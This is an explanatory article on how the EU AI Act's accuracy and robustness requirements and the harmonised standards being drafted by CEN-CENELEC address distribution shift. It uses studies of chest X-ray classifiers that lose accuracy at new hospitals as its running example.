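# How technical standards turn distribution-shift robustness into checkable legal requirements

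## Distribution shift, high-risk AI and harmonised standards

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test an AI system and the data it receives in use. Systems that learn from examples are sensitive to it, because a test on held-back examples predicts later performance only as far as the later data resemble those examples. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the companies behind certain "high-risk" systems to make them accurate and robust. Robustness is a system's ability to keep its performance within a stated tolerance under stated changes in its inputs or environment. The Act contains no tests or pass marks for this, and European standards bodies are working out how to supply them.

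### A chest X-ray classifier that changes hospitals

Suppose a company trains a program to detect pneumonia and other conditions on chest X-rays from one group of hospitals, then sells it to other hospitals. Before release, the company tests the program on X-rays it kept out of training, which also came from the first group. The buyers may have different scanners, older patients or fewer cases of pneumonia, and the test does not measure how well the program will work in their hospitals.

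Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained and tested models on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University network. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

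Much of the gap came from a shortcut: inferring the risk of pneumonia from the hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH ones, and a neural network could identify an image's hospital more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without looking at the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. This ranking did not help in Indiana. Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was spread between the two hospitals. Performance held up in Indiana when the rates were equal. A tenfold difference raised the score on test images from the two training hospitals, without a similar gain in Indiana. The original model also scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The figure of 0.931 was therefore inflated, and a buyer who relied on it would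 have been misled even if nothing about the Indiana images had been unusual.

Later work found the same weakness in other models and hospitals. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven model designs on each of four large public X-ray collections and tested them on the other three. They kept only images taken from one direction, to remove a known source of shift, but the models still performed substantially worse on collections they had not been trained on.

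### Three kinds of shift

In this notation, x is the input (the X-ray image) and y is the correct answer (the diagnosis). P(x) is the mix of images a system receives, P(y) is how common each diagnosis is, and P(y|x) is the probability of a diagnosis given an image. The subscripts "train" and "use" show whether a distribution applies in training or in use.

**Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs while the relation between input and answer holds:

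P_train(x) ≠ P_use(x), but P_train(y|x) = P_use(y|x).

*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reports that distribution shift in medical imaging commonly comes from differences in scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations. A hospital with many elderly patients sends the classifier a different mix of chest images, although any given image would still indicate the same diagnosis. The danger lies in images that the training set covered thinly or not at all. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) warns that performance is not guaranteed on kinds of variation missing from the training data. It also puts new scanners in a separate category, "acquisition shift", because they produce a different image of the same anatomy, which makes it less safe to assume that P(y|x), the probability of a diagnosis given the image, is unchanged.

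**Prior probability shift**, also called label shift or prevalence shift, is a change in the base rates while each condition looks the way it did before:

P_train(y) ≠ P_use(y), but P_train(x|y) = P_use(x|y).

A change in the base rate can greatly change how often a classifier's positive results are correct. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of patients with pneumonia and wrongly flags 10% of those without it, at every hospital. At Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate of 34.2%, about 82% of flagged patients have pneumonia. At the Indiana rate of 1.0%, about 8% do. This follows from Bayes' rule, P(y|x) = P(x|y)P(y)/P(x). When P(y) falls, a patient with the same image is less likely to have the disease. A developer who knows the new base rate can correct for it, for instance by weighting each training example by P_use(y)/P_train(y).

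**Concept shift** is a change in the relation itself, which can happen even where the images look as they always did:

P_train(y|x) ≠ P_use(y|x), with P_train(x) = P_use(x).

*Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes an example from chest X-rays. Patchy "ground-glass" areas that doctors once labelled as bacterial pneumonia might, after 2020, be labelled as COVID-19 pneumonia. Hospitals that grade the same finding by different rules create a similar problem, and Castro and colleagues note that correcting it may require experts to relabel some of the data. There is no general technical fix, because a system cannot behave robustly under arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels (*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, 2023).

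When a classifier moves from one real hospital to another, the three kinds of shift occur together. In the study by Zech and colleagues, the Mount Sinai patients were on average 16 years older than the NIH patients, pneumonia was nearly thirty times as common among them, and different software had extracted the diagnoses from the written reports. Telling the kinds apart still matters for oversight, because a hospital can detect a change in P(x) from the images alone, but to detect a pure change in P(y|x) it needs new diagnoses to compare with the classifier's output. In daily use, those diagnoses often arrive late or never.

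### Natural shift and deliberate manipulation

None of these changes is intended to fool the system. Researchers call the ability to withstand them natural robustness. Adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand inputs that someone has deliberately altered to cause an error. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) stress in *Lost in Vagueness* that attackers design these alterations, rather than making them at random, to be slight and to make a wrong answer as likely as possible. For the X-ray classifier, a blurred image from a portable machine is a natural perturbation, while an adversarial one is a pattern of pixel changes that makes the software miss a tumour but that a radiologist wouldn't notice.

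Natural shift and deliberate attacks call for different tests. For natural shift, a tester can collect or simulate the conditions that a system is likely to meet and measure how often it fails. For attacks, an average failure rate is of little use, and the tester has to search for the worst input within the attacker's reach. How much weight each deserves depends on how the system is used. Tamponi and colleagues contrast self-driving cars, for which protection against attacks is crucial, with models that epidemiologists use to forecast the spread of a virus, for which it may hardly matter.

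### High-risk systems, providers and deployers

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and legally requires accuracy and robustness only for high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, covered by an EU product safety law listed in the Act's Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. A system can also be high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive applications. Examples on the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, include exam scoring, software that sorts job applications, credit scoring and remote biometric identification.

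The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrows the term "safety component" to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. Functions that only add convenience or improve efficiency no longer count. The amendment also largely removes machinery from the Act's direct reach. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the main technical requirements for AI in machines will now go into the EU's machinery law.

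Medical devices did not get the same treatment, which the industry association DIGITALEUROPE regretted in *AI omnibus* (2026) because it had wanted an end to overlapping obligations. An X-ray classifier sold for diagnosis is a medical device in its own right, so it remains subject to both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act, whose high-risk rules apply to it from 2 August 2028. That could still change. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to the part of Annex I that now covers machinery, as LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reported. In September 2026 the German TÜV association, which represents testing and inspection companies, was still warning against such a move in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026).

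Most of the duties fall on the provider, who develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer uses the system under their own authority in the course of their work. In the example, the software company is the provider and each hospital that buys the classifier is a deployer. The split matters for distribution shift because the provider tests the system before the sale, but the new data appear at the deployer's site.

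### How EU product law divides the work

The AI Act follows the EU's long-standing approach to product safety. Legislators write "essential requirements", which state the result a product must achieve, and leave the technical means to standards. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) describes how the manufacturer checks the product against the requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, which lets the product circulate throughout the EU market.

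A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, a system that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities must treat the system as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission, this puts the burden on public authorities "to disprove conformity". The presumption is limited to those requirements, and an annex to each cited standard shows which clause covers which requirement.

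Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, and a provider may choose another method and show with its own evidence that the system meets the law. But few companies can afford to, and Gornet and Maxwell describe using harmonised standards as almost obligatory for firms that want to stay competitive. They cite *Fra.bo*, a 2012 case before the EU's Court of Justice, as a sign that such standards can be binding in practice, because proving compliance any other way takes more time and money. Whoever writes the robustness standard will therefore decide much of what the legal duty means for ordinary providers.

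CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, write the harmonised standards for AI. Both are private associations, not EU agencies. Their joint committee for AI, JTC 21, has existed since June 2021 and brings together experts from companies, universities and civil society, who join through their national standards bodies. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including data quality, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

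The International Organisation for Standardisation (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are the worldwide equivalents of CEN and CENELEC. Documents they publish jointly are labelled "ISO/IEC". European bodies often adopt such international documents outright. Gornet and Maxwell report that almost 33% of CEN's publications come from ISO and 73% of CENELEC's from IEC. This borrowing has limits for the AI Act because, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, existing international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act aims to protect the people the system affects.

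Work on the harmonised standards is late. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had by then published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. A provider of an X-ray classifier therefore had no harmonised standard on accuracy or robustness to follow.

### What makes a requirement checkable

The requirement that "the classifier must work at other hospitals" is reasonable but too vague to test, because two assessors could examine the same system and disagree, each with good reasons. To settle the matter, they need a stated operating domain (the range of inputs, users and surroundings in which the system is supposed to work), a metric, an acceptance threshold below which the system fails, and a procedure for collecting the data and measuring performance.

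Each of these choices can determine whether a system passes. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital*, trained two classifiers on NIH images and tested them at Stanford Hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. On the eight findings that NIH and Stanford had in common, the average AUC of one classifier fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks patients, but a classifier in use raises an alarm when a score crosses a cut-off, and the researchers had set the cut-offs on NIH data. With those cut-offs, the classifier's sensitivity to oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 0.424 at NIH to 0.008 at Stanford, where it caught one case out of 121. Its AUC for oedema at Stanford was still 0.83. The classifier would therefore have met a requirement for an AUC of at least 0.80 while failing almost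 any requirement for sensitivity.

The Hanoi results show how much test results depend on domain and procedure. Average AUC on the shared findings was higher in Hanoi (0.893) than at NIH (0.829), which Chapagai and colleagues attribute partly to cleaner labels. None of the 3,000 Hanoi images showed oedema, so testing on them could not have revealed the failure at Stanford. The Hanoi images were also all of adults and taken with the beam passing from back to front, while most of the Stanford images with a recorded view were taken from front to back. A provider that had tested only in Hanoi would have had a good result but no evidence about either problem.

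Careful drafting can deal only with the kinds of distribution shift that someone has anticipated. No standard written in 2018 could have required tests on COVID-19 pneumonia, and a provider today cannot list every scanner, treatment or disease that a hospital will see during the product's life. The Joint Research Centre accepts that standards may be unable to prescribe how to measure robustness for every system, and expects them to set criteria by which providers choose their own measures. Tamponi and colleagues fear that such general criteria will leave providers too much room for interpretation and arbitrary choices. Precise rules also carry a risk, because a provider can make a test easy to define and pass by declaring a narrow domain, which leaves the hospital without evidence of how the system will behave outside it.

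## What Article 15 requires and what it leaves open

Article 15 of the AI Act makes accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity legal requirements for high-risk systems. Its five paragraphs contain no test or threshold, and they don't use the term "distribution shift". Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, which left the article's wording unchanged, it applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Annex I products, such as the X-ray classifier. Whether the classifier must keep working when it moves to a new hospital depends on the interpretation of a few ordinary words in Article 15 and on three neighbouring articles.

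### An appropriate level throughout the lifecycle

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that it achieves "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and performs "consistently in those respects" throughout its lifecycle. Article 3 defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, but the Act does not define accuracy, robustness, consistency or lifecycle.

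Recital 74 ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Courts use recitals, which form the preamble of an EU law, to interpret its articles, but recitals create no duties of their own. However, Article 8 makes the same two reference points binding for all the requirements on high-risk systems.

The level that counts as appropriate depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider defines. For example, more misses are acceptable from a classifier that only moves urgent X-rays to the front of the queue than from one that replaces a second radiologist, because a doctor will still read every image in the queue.

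### Measurement methods and declared accuracy

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, working with bodies such as metrology (measurement science) authorities. Recital 74 mentions two EU directives on weighing and measuring instruments in this context. Under one of them, Directive 2014/32/EU, instruments such as water meters have a maximum permissible error that they must stay within under stated operating conditions, such as a range of flow rates and temperatures. The AI Act sets neither an error limit nor a range of operating conditions for the X-ray classifier, and paragraph 2 sets no deadline for supplying them.

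Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to declare the system's levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics. This gives hospitals and authorities a claim they can check, but the provider chooses the metric. A provider of the classifier that Chapagai and colleagues tested at Stanford could have declared a correct and respectable AUC for oedema without revealing that the software missed nearly every case. Recital 74 offers some protection by urging providers to avoid "misunderstandings or misleading statements".

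### Faults, feedback loops and attacks

Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment, particularly those arising from interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, and may use redundancy, such as backups and fail-safe plans. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns this paragraph into questions for providers of recruitment software built on language models. For instance, providers would have to explain where they keep redundant copies of critical models and data and, if the system relies on another company's general-purpose model, which contractual safeguards protect its robustness.

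Redundancy protects against a server crash but does little against distribution shift, because two copies of a classifier will misread an unfamiliar X-ray in the same way. A backup helps with distribution shift only if it works differently from the classifier, as when a radiologist reads the same X-ray.

Paragraph 4 also requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Such a feedback loop is a distribution shift that the system itself causes. For example, suppose recruitment software learns from the careers of the people an employer hires. If it wrongly gives low scores to applicants from a certain background, the employer hires few of them, and the software receives little evidence that the scores were wrong. The duty does not cover systems that stop learning at release, even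 though a fixed medical classifier cannot adapt when the patient population changes.

Paragraph 5 requires systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It lists several techniques, including data poisoning (tampering with training data) and adversarial examples (inputs designed to cause a mistake). Article 15 is therefore much more specific about deliberate manipulation than about ordinary changes in the data.

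### Whether the wording covers distribution shift

The most direct argument that Article 15 covers distribution shift rests on the word "consistently" in paragraph 1. That paragraph requires consistent performance in accuracy, among other respects, throughout a system's lifecycle, which continues after the sale, when new scanners and patients arrive. The requirement concerns the level of accuracy, so a classifier that misses far more cases of oedema at a new hospital has not performed consistently, even if it always gives the same image the same score.

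The provider could better reply that "throughout their lifecycle" refers to time, not place. On that reading, paragraph 1 would require the provider to deal with gradual change at hospitals that already use the classifier, but would not apply to a sale to a different kind of hospital. Article 9 weakens this reply by requiring tests to ensure that systems "perform consistently for their intended purpose". If the provider sells the classifier for use in any European hospital, its intended purpose includes use in different kinds of hospital.

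Paragraph 4 does not clearly cover distribution shift. A badly calibrated scanner is a fault in the environment, and a wrong entry in a patient's record is an error, but a patient population older than the one in the training data is neither. It might count as an inconsistency, but only if the word can include that mismatch between the hospital and the training data. The paragraph refers to inconsistencies "within the system or the environment in which the system operates", and a hospital full of elderly patients may contain no inconsistency.

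Recital 75 fills part of this gap. It calls for resilience to harmful behaviour that results from limitations of the system or its environment, such as "errors, faults, inconsistencies, unexpected situations". Thin training data are a limitation of the system, and an image from a scanner not represented in those data is an unexpected situation. However, the legislators left "unexpected situations" out of paragraph 4. A court could use the recital to read the paragraph broadly, or it could treat the omission as deliberate. The broad reading seems more likely to prevail because nothing in paragraph 4 excludes it and it fits the Act's aim of protecting health and safety.

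The same recital suggests that a system might safely interrupt its operation outside "certain predetermined boundaries". This presupposes a stated operating domain, which Article 15 does not expressly require. The recital also implies that a system can be legally robust by withholding an output. For example, a classifier that detected an unfamiliar image and passed it to a radiologist without a score would follow the recital, even if its accuracy on such images had not improved.

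Researchers who turn Article 15 into practical checks tend to assume that it covers distribution shift. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) counts data drift, a change in the data over time, among the risks that the article addresses. It includes a check that the provider monitors changes in the data distribution and evaluates how the system behaves under them. This check comes from a manual by ISACA, an association of IT auditors, rather than from the wording of the Act, so it is better evidence of what auditors will look for than of what a court would decide.

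### What Articles 9, 10 and 13 add

Article 9 requires continuous risk management. The provider must identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" of using the system as intended, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. Anyone who sells X-ray software today can foresee a loss of accuracy at new hospitals, because Zech and colleagues reported it in 2018. For surprises such as a new disease, the provider must also evaluate further risks using the monitoring data collected after release under Article 72. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

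Article 9 also comes closer than any other provision to requiring a pass mark. Before release, providers must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Because the thresholds must be defined first, a provider cannot run the test and then choose one that the system clears. The Act does not explain "probabilistic", but a natural reading is that the provider must allow for chance in the results.

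Suppose the threshold is a sensitivity of 80%, which the provider must show with 95% confidence. If the classifier finds pneumonia in all n patients who have it, the lower limit for its true sensitivity is the value s for which sⁿ = 0.05. With ten patients, s is 0.74, so even a perfect result fails to meet the threshold. The provider needs at least 14 patients if the classifier misses none, and 22 if it misses one. Article 9 does not specify which hospitals the patients must come from, although a test for distribution shift depends on which hospitals are chosen.

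*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026), a study of AI that works with magnetic sensors, offers one way to fill this gap. In its minimal test, a developer trains the same model 59 times, each time holding back some devices for testing, and then checks performance once on later recordings. With 59 independent runs, the developer can be 95% confident that at least 95% of further runs would match or exceed the worst result, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The minimal test needed 0.68% of the computing power of the full study. The study links its method to Articles 9, 15 and 72 but does not offer a legal assessment.

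Article 10 covers the data a provider uses to build and test its system. Data sets must be "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose. They must also take into account, as far as that purpose requires, the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, and the provider must identify data gaps that prevent compliance. A provider that trained its classifier on data from one American hospital would struggle to justify selling it across Europe under these rules. Differences in staff behaviour also matter, for example if radiographers at one hospital take more front-to-back images than those at another.

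However, representative data do not guarantee robust performance. Article 10 lets a provider meet its criteria with a combination of data sets. Even if the combined set has the right overall mix of ages, scanners and diseases, a model trained on it could learn to infer the diagnosis from the hospital, as happened in the study by Zech and colleagues.

Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect. Article 15 imposes this duty only for accuracy. The instructions must also describe any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect those levels, which is the closest any binding provision in the Act comes to describing distribution shift. A provider that knows its classifier misses oedema on front-to-back images must tell the hospital. If it has never tested such images,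 it may still have to mention them as a foreseeable problem, but it cannot say how large the problem is.

All these duties depend on the intended purpose, so a provider can reduce them by declaring a narrow operating domain. But Article 13 requires the provider to tell the hospital about this limit, and the hospital can then decide not to buy the classifier or not to use it on patients outside that domain.

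### Nolte, Rateike and Finck on the unclear terms

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares the language of Article 15 with that of machine-learning research. Researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both natural changes and attacks, whereas the Act uses the word for only part of this. In the paper's reading, robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions to performance, but robustness under paragraph 4 concerns unintended disturbances, while cybersecurity under paragraph 5 concerns deliberate acts by third parties. The paper places distribution shift under paragraph 4.

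The classification affects what evidence a provider needs. Under a paragraph that the Digital Omnibus added to Article 42, a high-risk system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it fulfils the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of products with digital elements. Under Recital 77, this does not affect the requirements on robustness and accuracy. A provider of recruitment software could therefore use compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act to satisfy Article 15(5), but would still need separate evidence that the software works reliably when the mix of applicants changes.

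Some changes are hard to classify as either attacks or ordinary shifts in the data. When applicants learn that a screening tool favours certain phrases, many will add them to their CVs. They do this deliberately, but few people would call them attackers, and the provider sees only that the CVs have changed.

Nolte and colleagues identify "consistently", "lifecycle" and "as resilient as possible" as unclear. "Consistently" is unclear because performance can stay stable on one metric and fall sharply on another. When pneumonia becomes rarer, for example, a classifier's sensitivity can hold steady while most of its alarms become false. An assessor who looked only at sensitivity would call this performance consistent and miss the decline that radiologists would notice when checking the alarms.

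The term "lifecycle" leaves it unclear how long a provider is responsible for a system. Article 13 refers to a system's "expected lifetime", and the Act does not explain how the two terms relate. If a hospital keeps using an old version of the classifier after the provider stops supporting it, the provider could argue that the lifecycle has ended.

"As resilient as possible" is in tension with the "appropriate level" in paragraph 1. A provider may stop once it reaches an appropriate level, but "as possible" suggests that it must keep improving the system for as long as improvement is feasible. A provider also cannot always maximise accuracy and robustness together. Tamponi and colleagues point out that a training technique called batch normalisation improves accuracy but makes some models more vulnerable to attack. The Act does not say how much accuracy a provider may give up for robustness,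 or whether an improvement can count as impossible because of its cost.

Nolte and colleagues want to bring the legal terms and machine-learning research closer together, and they address their analysis to the people who write harmonised standards, Commission guidelines and the measurement methods that paragraph 2 foresees. Clarifying the terms in these documents avoids reopening the law, but it leaves technical committees with some questions that are not technical. For example, a committee can choose a formula for variation in accuracy, but deciding how much variation patients should have to accept requires a judgement about tolerable harm.

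### The case for open wording

Vague terms also have defenders, whose first argument is proportionality. Article 15 applies to exam scoring, credit scoring and medical diagnosis alike, so any single threshold would be too lax for some of these and needlessly strict for others. Teichmann argues in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) that requirements should become stricter as risks become more severe and more uncertain. He interprets the Act through a principle from safety regulation, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under ALARP, a company must keep reducing a risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Regulators accept the remaining risk because the system is useful.

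The Act's text only partly fits this principle. Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible" and does not mention cost. Collecting X-rays from one more hospital is nearly always technically feasible, so Article 9, read literally, might require a provider to continue even after the expense became grossly disproportionate, when ALARP would let it stop. Other parts of the article give Teichmann's reading more support, because they limit it to risks that providers can "reasonably" mitigate and require the remaining risk to be acceptable, not zero.

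The Digital Omnibus also lets the Commission limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 for AI in Annex I products where the product's own safety law already gives equivalent or better protection. These limits must not lower the overall level of protection. The Commission must specify the cases by 2 August 2027, a year before the high-risk rules start to apply to medical devices. The provider of an X-ray classifier therefore does not yet know whether all of Article 15 will apply to the classifier.

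A second argument is technological neutrality, the principle that a law should set the result and leave the technique open. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers tested a kidney cancer model against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis model on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Although the systems were similar, a law that required only one of these tests for both would not have covered the danger examined in the other study.

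The reference to the state of the art also lets the duty grow stricter without an amendment. Tamponi and colleagues understand the term as widely accepted good practice at a given time, so providers do not have to adopt a promising laboratory method at once. If hospitals and manufacturers come to treat a method for detecting unfamiliar X-rays as routine, a provider that omits the method will find it harder to call its system appropriately robust. But a provider planning a product for 2028 must guess what good practice will be by then.

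These are good reasons to keep numbers out of Article 15, but they do not explain why its central terms are undefined. The article could have required every provider to state which aspect of performance must remain stable, under which changes and within what tolerance, while leaving the values to each sector. Tamponi and colleagues call the first two elements "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". Article 9 already requires providers to set metrics and thresholds before testing, but no article expressly requires them to list the changes the system must withstand. For now, that task falls to the standards bodies.

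## How a Commission request becomes a standard with legal effect

A harmonised standard for the AI Act gains its legal effect in seven steps:

1. The Commission adopts a standardisation request, which CEN and CENELEC can accept or refuse.
2. Their joint committee, JTC 21, opens a work item (the formal project for one standard) and gives it to a working group.
3. Experts in the working group write a working draft.
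4. In the public enquiry, national standards bodies publish the draft, collect comments and vote on it.
5. The national bodies normally vote once more, on the revised text, and CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard.
6. The Commission assesses whether the standard fulfils the request and covers the legal requirements it claims to cover.
7. The Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins.

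The robustness standard had not reached the fourth step by August 2026, more than three years after the Commission first asked for it. A standard on quality management completed the procedure in October 2026.

### The request of June 2025

The European Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. In September 2024, after the Act's wording was final, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. The Commission therefore replaced the first request with *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), numbered C(2025) 3871. The new request covers the same ten areas, with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate items. It set a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away, but CEN and CENELEC had published none of the harmonised standards by that date.

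Annex II to the request sets a general requirement that the standards include, "where applicable", testing procedures, "objectively verifiable criteria" and workable methods for assessing compliance. The committee still has a good deal of freedom, because the specifications may be "technology-based, process-based or methodology-based".

Suppose one clause required the provider of the X-ray classifier to record how it had considered changes of scanner. An assessor could objectively verify that the record exists without learning anything about how the classifier performs on other scanners. Another clause might test the classifier by requiring the provider to measure its sensitivity at three hospitals that supplied no training data and report the lowest result. Both clauses arguably satisfy Annex II.

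### Four paragraphs on accuracy, two sentences on robustness

In section 2.6 of Annex II, the Commission says the standard must ensure an appropriate level of accuracy and require providers to select, declare and reliably measure their metrics, taking into account the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, and warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", which is only one possible metric. Where justified, the standard must also provide metrics for particular kinds of system. JTC 21 could therefore require diagnostic software to meet a target for sensitivity as well as for AUC, the ranking measure that did not reveal the missed oedema cases at Stanford.

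The two sentences of section 2.7, on robustness, call for specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 15(4). The section doesn't define robustness, require providers to measure it, or call for metrics for particular systems. Since Article 15(4) doesn't clearly cover distribution shift, the committee could satisfy the wording of section 2.7 with clauses on backups and faulty inputs, without requiring a test at a new hospital.

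Two other passages in Annex II make that outcome harder to defend. In one, the Commission tells CEN and CENELEC to keep the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity standards coherent so that they meet Article 15(1), which requires consistent performance throughout the lifecycle. In the other, it tells them to take the Act's recitals fully into account, and Recital 75 calls for resilience to "unexpected situations". If JTC 21 left out distribution shift altogether, it would disregard both instructions. But the Commission does not specify which standard should cover the subject, so the accuracy experts and the robustness experts could each leave it to the other group.

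### How Annex Z links clauses to the law

The annex that the Commission calls Annex Z matches a standard's clauses to the law. It must also list the relevant legal requirements that the standard omits or covers only in part. The standard itself must keep the clauses a provider needs for legal compliance separate from the rest.

For example, suppose clause 6 of a robustness standard covers backup components and clause 7 covers tests at new hospitals. If Annex Z links clause 6 to Article 15(4) but does not link clause 7 to any article, a provider can skip the hospital tests and keep the presumption of conformity for Article 15(4). Clause 7 would be only a recommendation under the AI Act. A hospital that wants to know what a declaration of conformity means for robustness will have to read Annex Z as well as the tests.

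The request also limits borrowing from other standards. ISO and IEC already have a series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029, which is listed in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's public portal on quality and standards. JTC 21 may build on such documents if they are compatible with the AI Act's purpose and approach. But JTC 21 cannot claim that a clause covers legal requirements when the clause only refers to another standard that addresses them.

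### Where the robustness standard stands

JTC 21 originally planned to cover both accuracy and robustness in one text, prEN 18229-2, the second part of a series called "AI trustworthiness framework" ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). National standards bodies adopt European standards as their own, so their catalogues roughly show how far each text has progressed. According to the Serbian catalogue entry, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a comment period on the combined draft closed on 6 January 2026. The entry gives the stage as 20.60, which belongs to the preparatory phase; codes for public enquiries begin with 40.

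By July 2026 the plan had changed. Portail Qualité listed Part 2 as transparency and Part 3 as human oversight, with no part on accuracy or robustness. On 4 August the German standards body DIN opened projects for two new parts, Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness. Later that month, DIN's catalogue entries for Part 4 and Part 5 (*AI trustworthiness framework*) each gave a work-item number and the responsible working group, but no draft.

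Neither entry gives a reason for the split. The new numbering suggests one, because each part now corresponds to one area of the Commission's request, in the same order:

| Part of EN 18229 | Subject | Area in the request | AI Act provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | 3 | Article 12 |
| 2 | Transparency | 4 | Article 13 |
| 3 | Human oversight | 5 | Article 14 |
| 4 | Accuracy | 6 | Article 15(3) |
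| 5 | Robustness | 7 | Article 15(4) |

This arrangement should make each Annex Z easier to write, and a delay in one part need not hold up the others. The drawback for distribution shift is that a fall in accuracy at a new hospital concerns both Part 4 and Part 5, so JTC 21 now has to coordinate two documents to cover it once and properly.

The renumbering also makes it easy to pick up the wrong draft. In November 2026, DIN still listed Part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", with a draft dated January 2027, but the summary describes a document about transparency. The draft suggests that the transparency standard is at or near public enquiry, but it isn't evidence of progress on robustness.

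### The decision to allow a skipped vote

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the delayed standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then give final comments. If the national bodies approve a draft in the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC can skip the formal vote and publish it.

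Skipping the vote saves time but weakens the enquiry. JTC 21 will address comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, which it starts preparing after publication. Suppose a patients' group notices that a draft lets providers test only at hospitals they choose. If the national bodies approve the draft anyway, the first edition will still allow this, and the Commission may cite that edition while JTC 21 works on the second.

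A first edition with a known gap can still help a provider who would otherwise have no standard. But it could leave market authorities worse off than if there were no standard, because the presumption of conformity would require them to prove that a system passing the weak test breaks the law. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and stress that the enquiry remains open to all stakeholders.

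### The Commission's assessment and the case of EN 18286

A finished standard goes to the Commission, which can refuse to cite it. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission described how it assesses standards. Its officials use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Tests must be reproducible, and the wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices. Requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company. A robustness clause that only required providers to employ qualified testers would therefore fit these criteria poorly.

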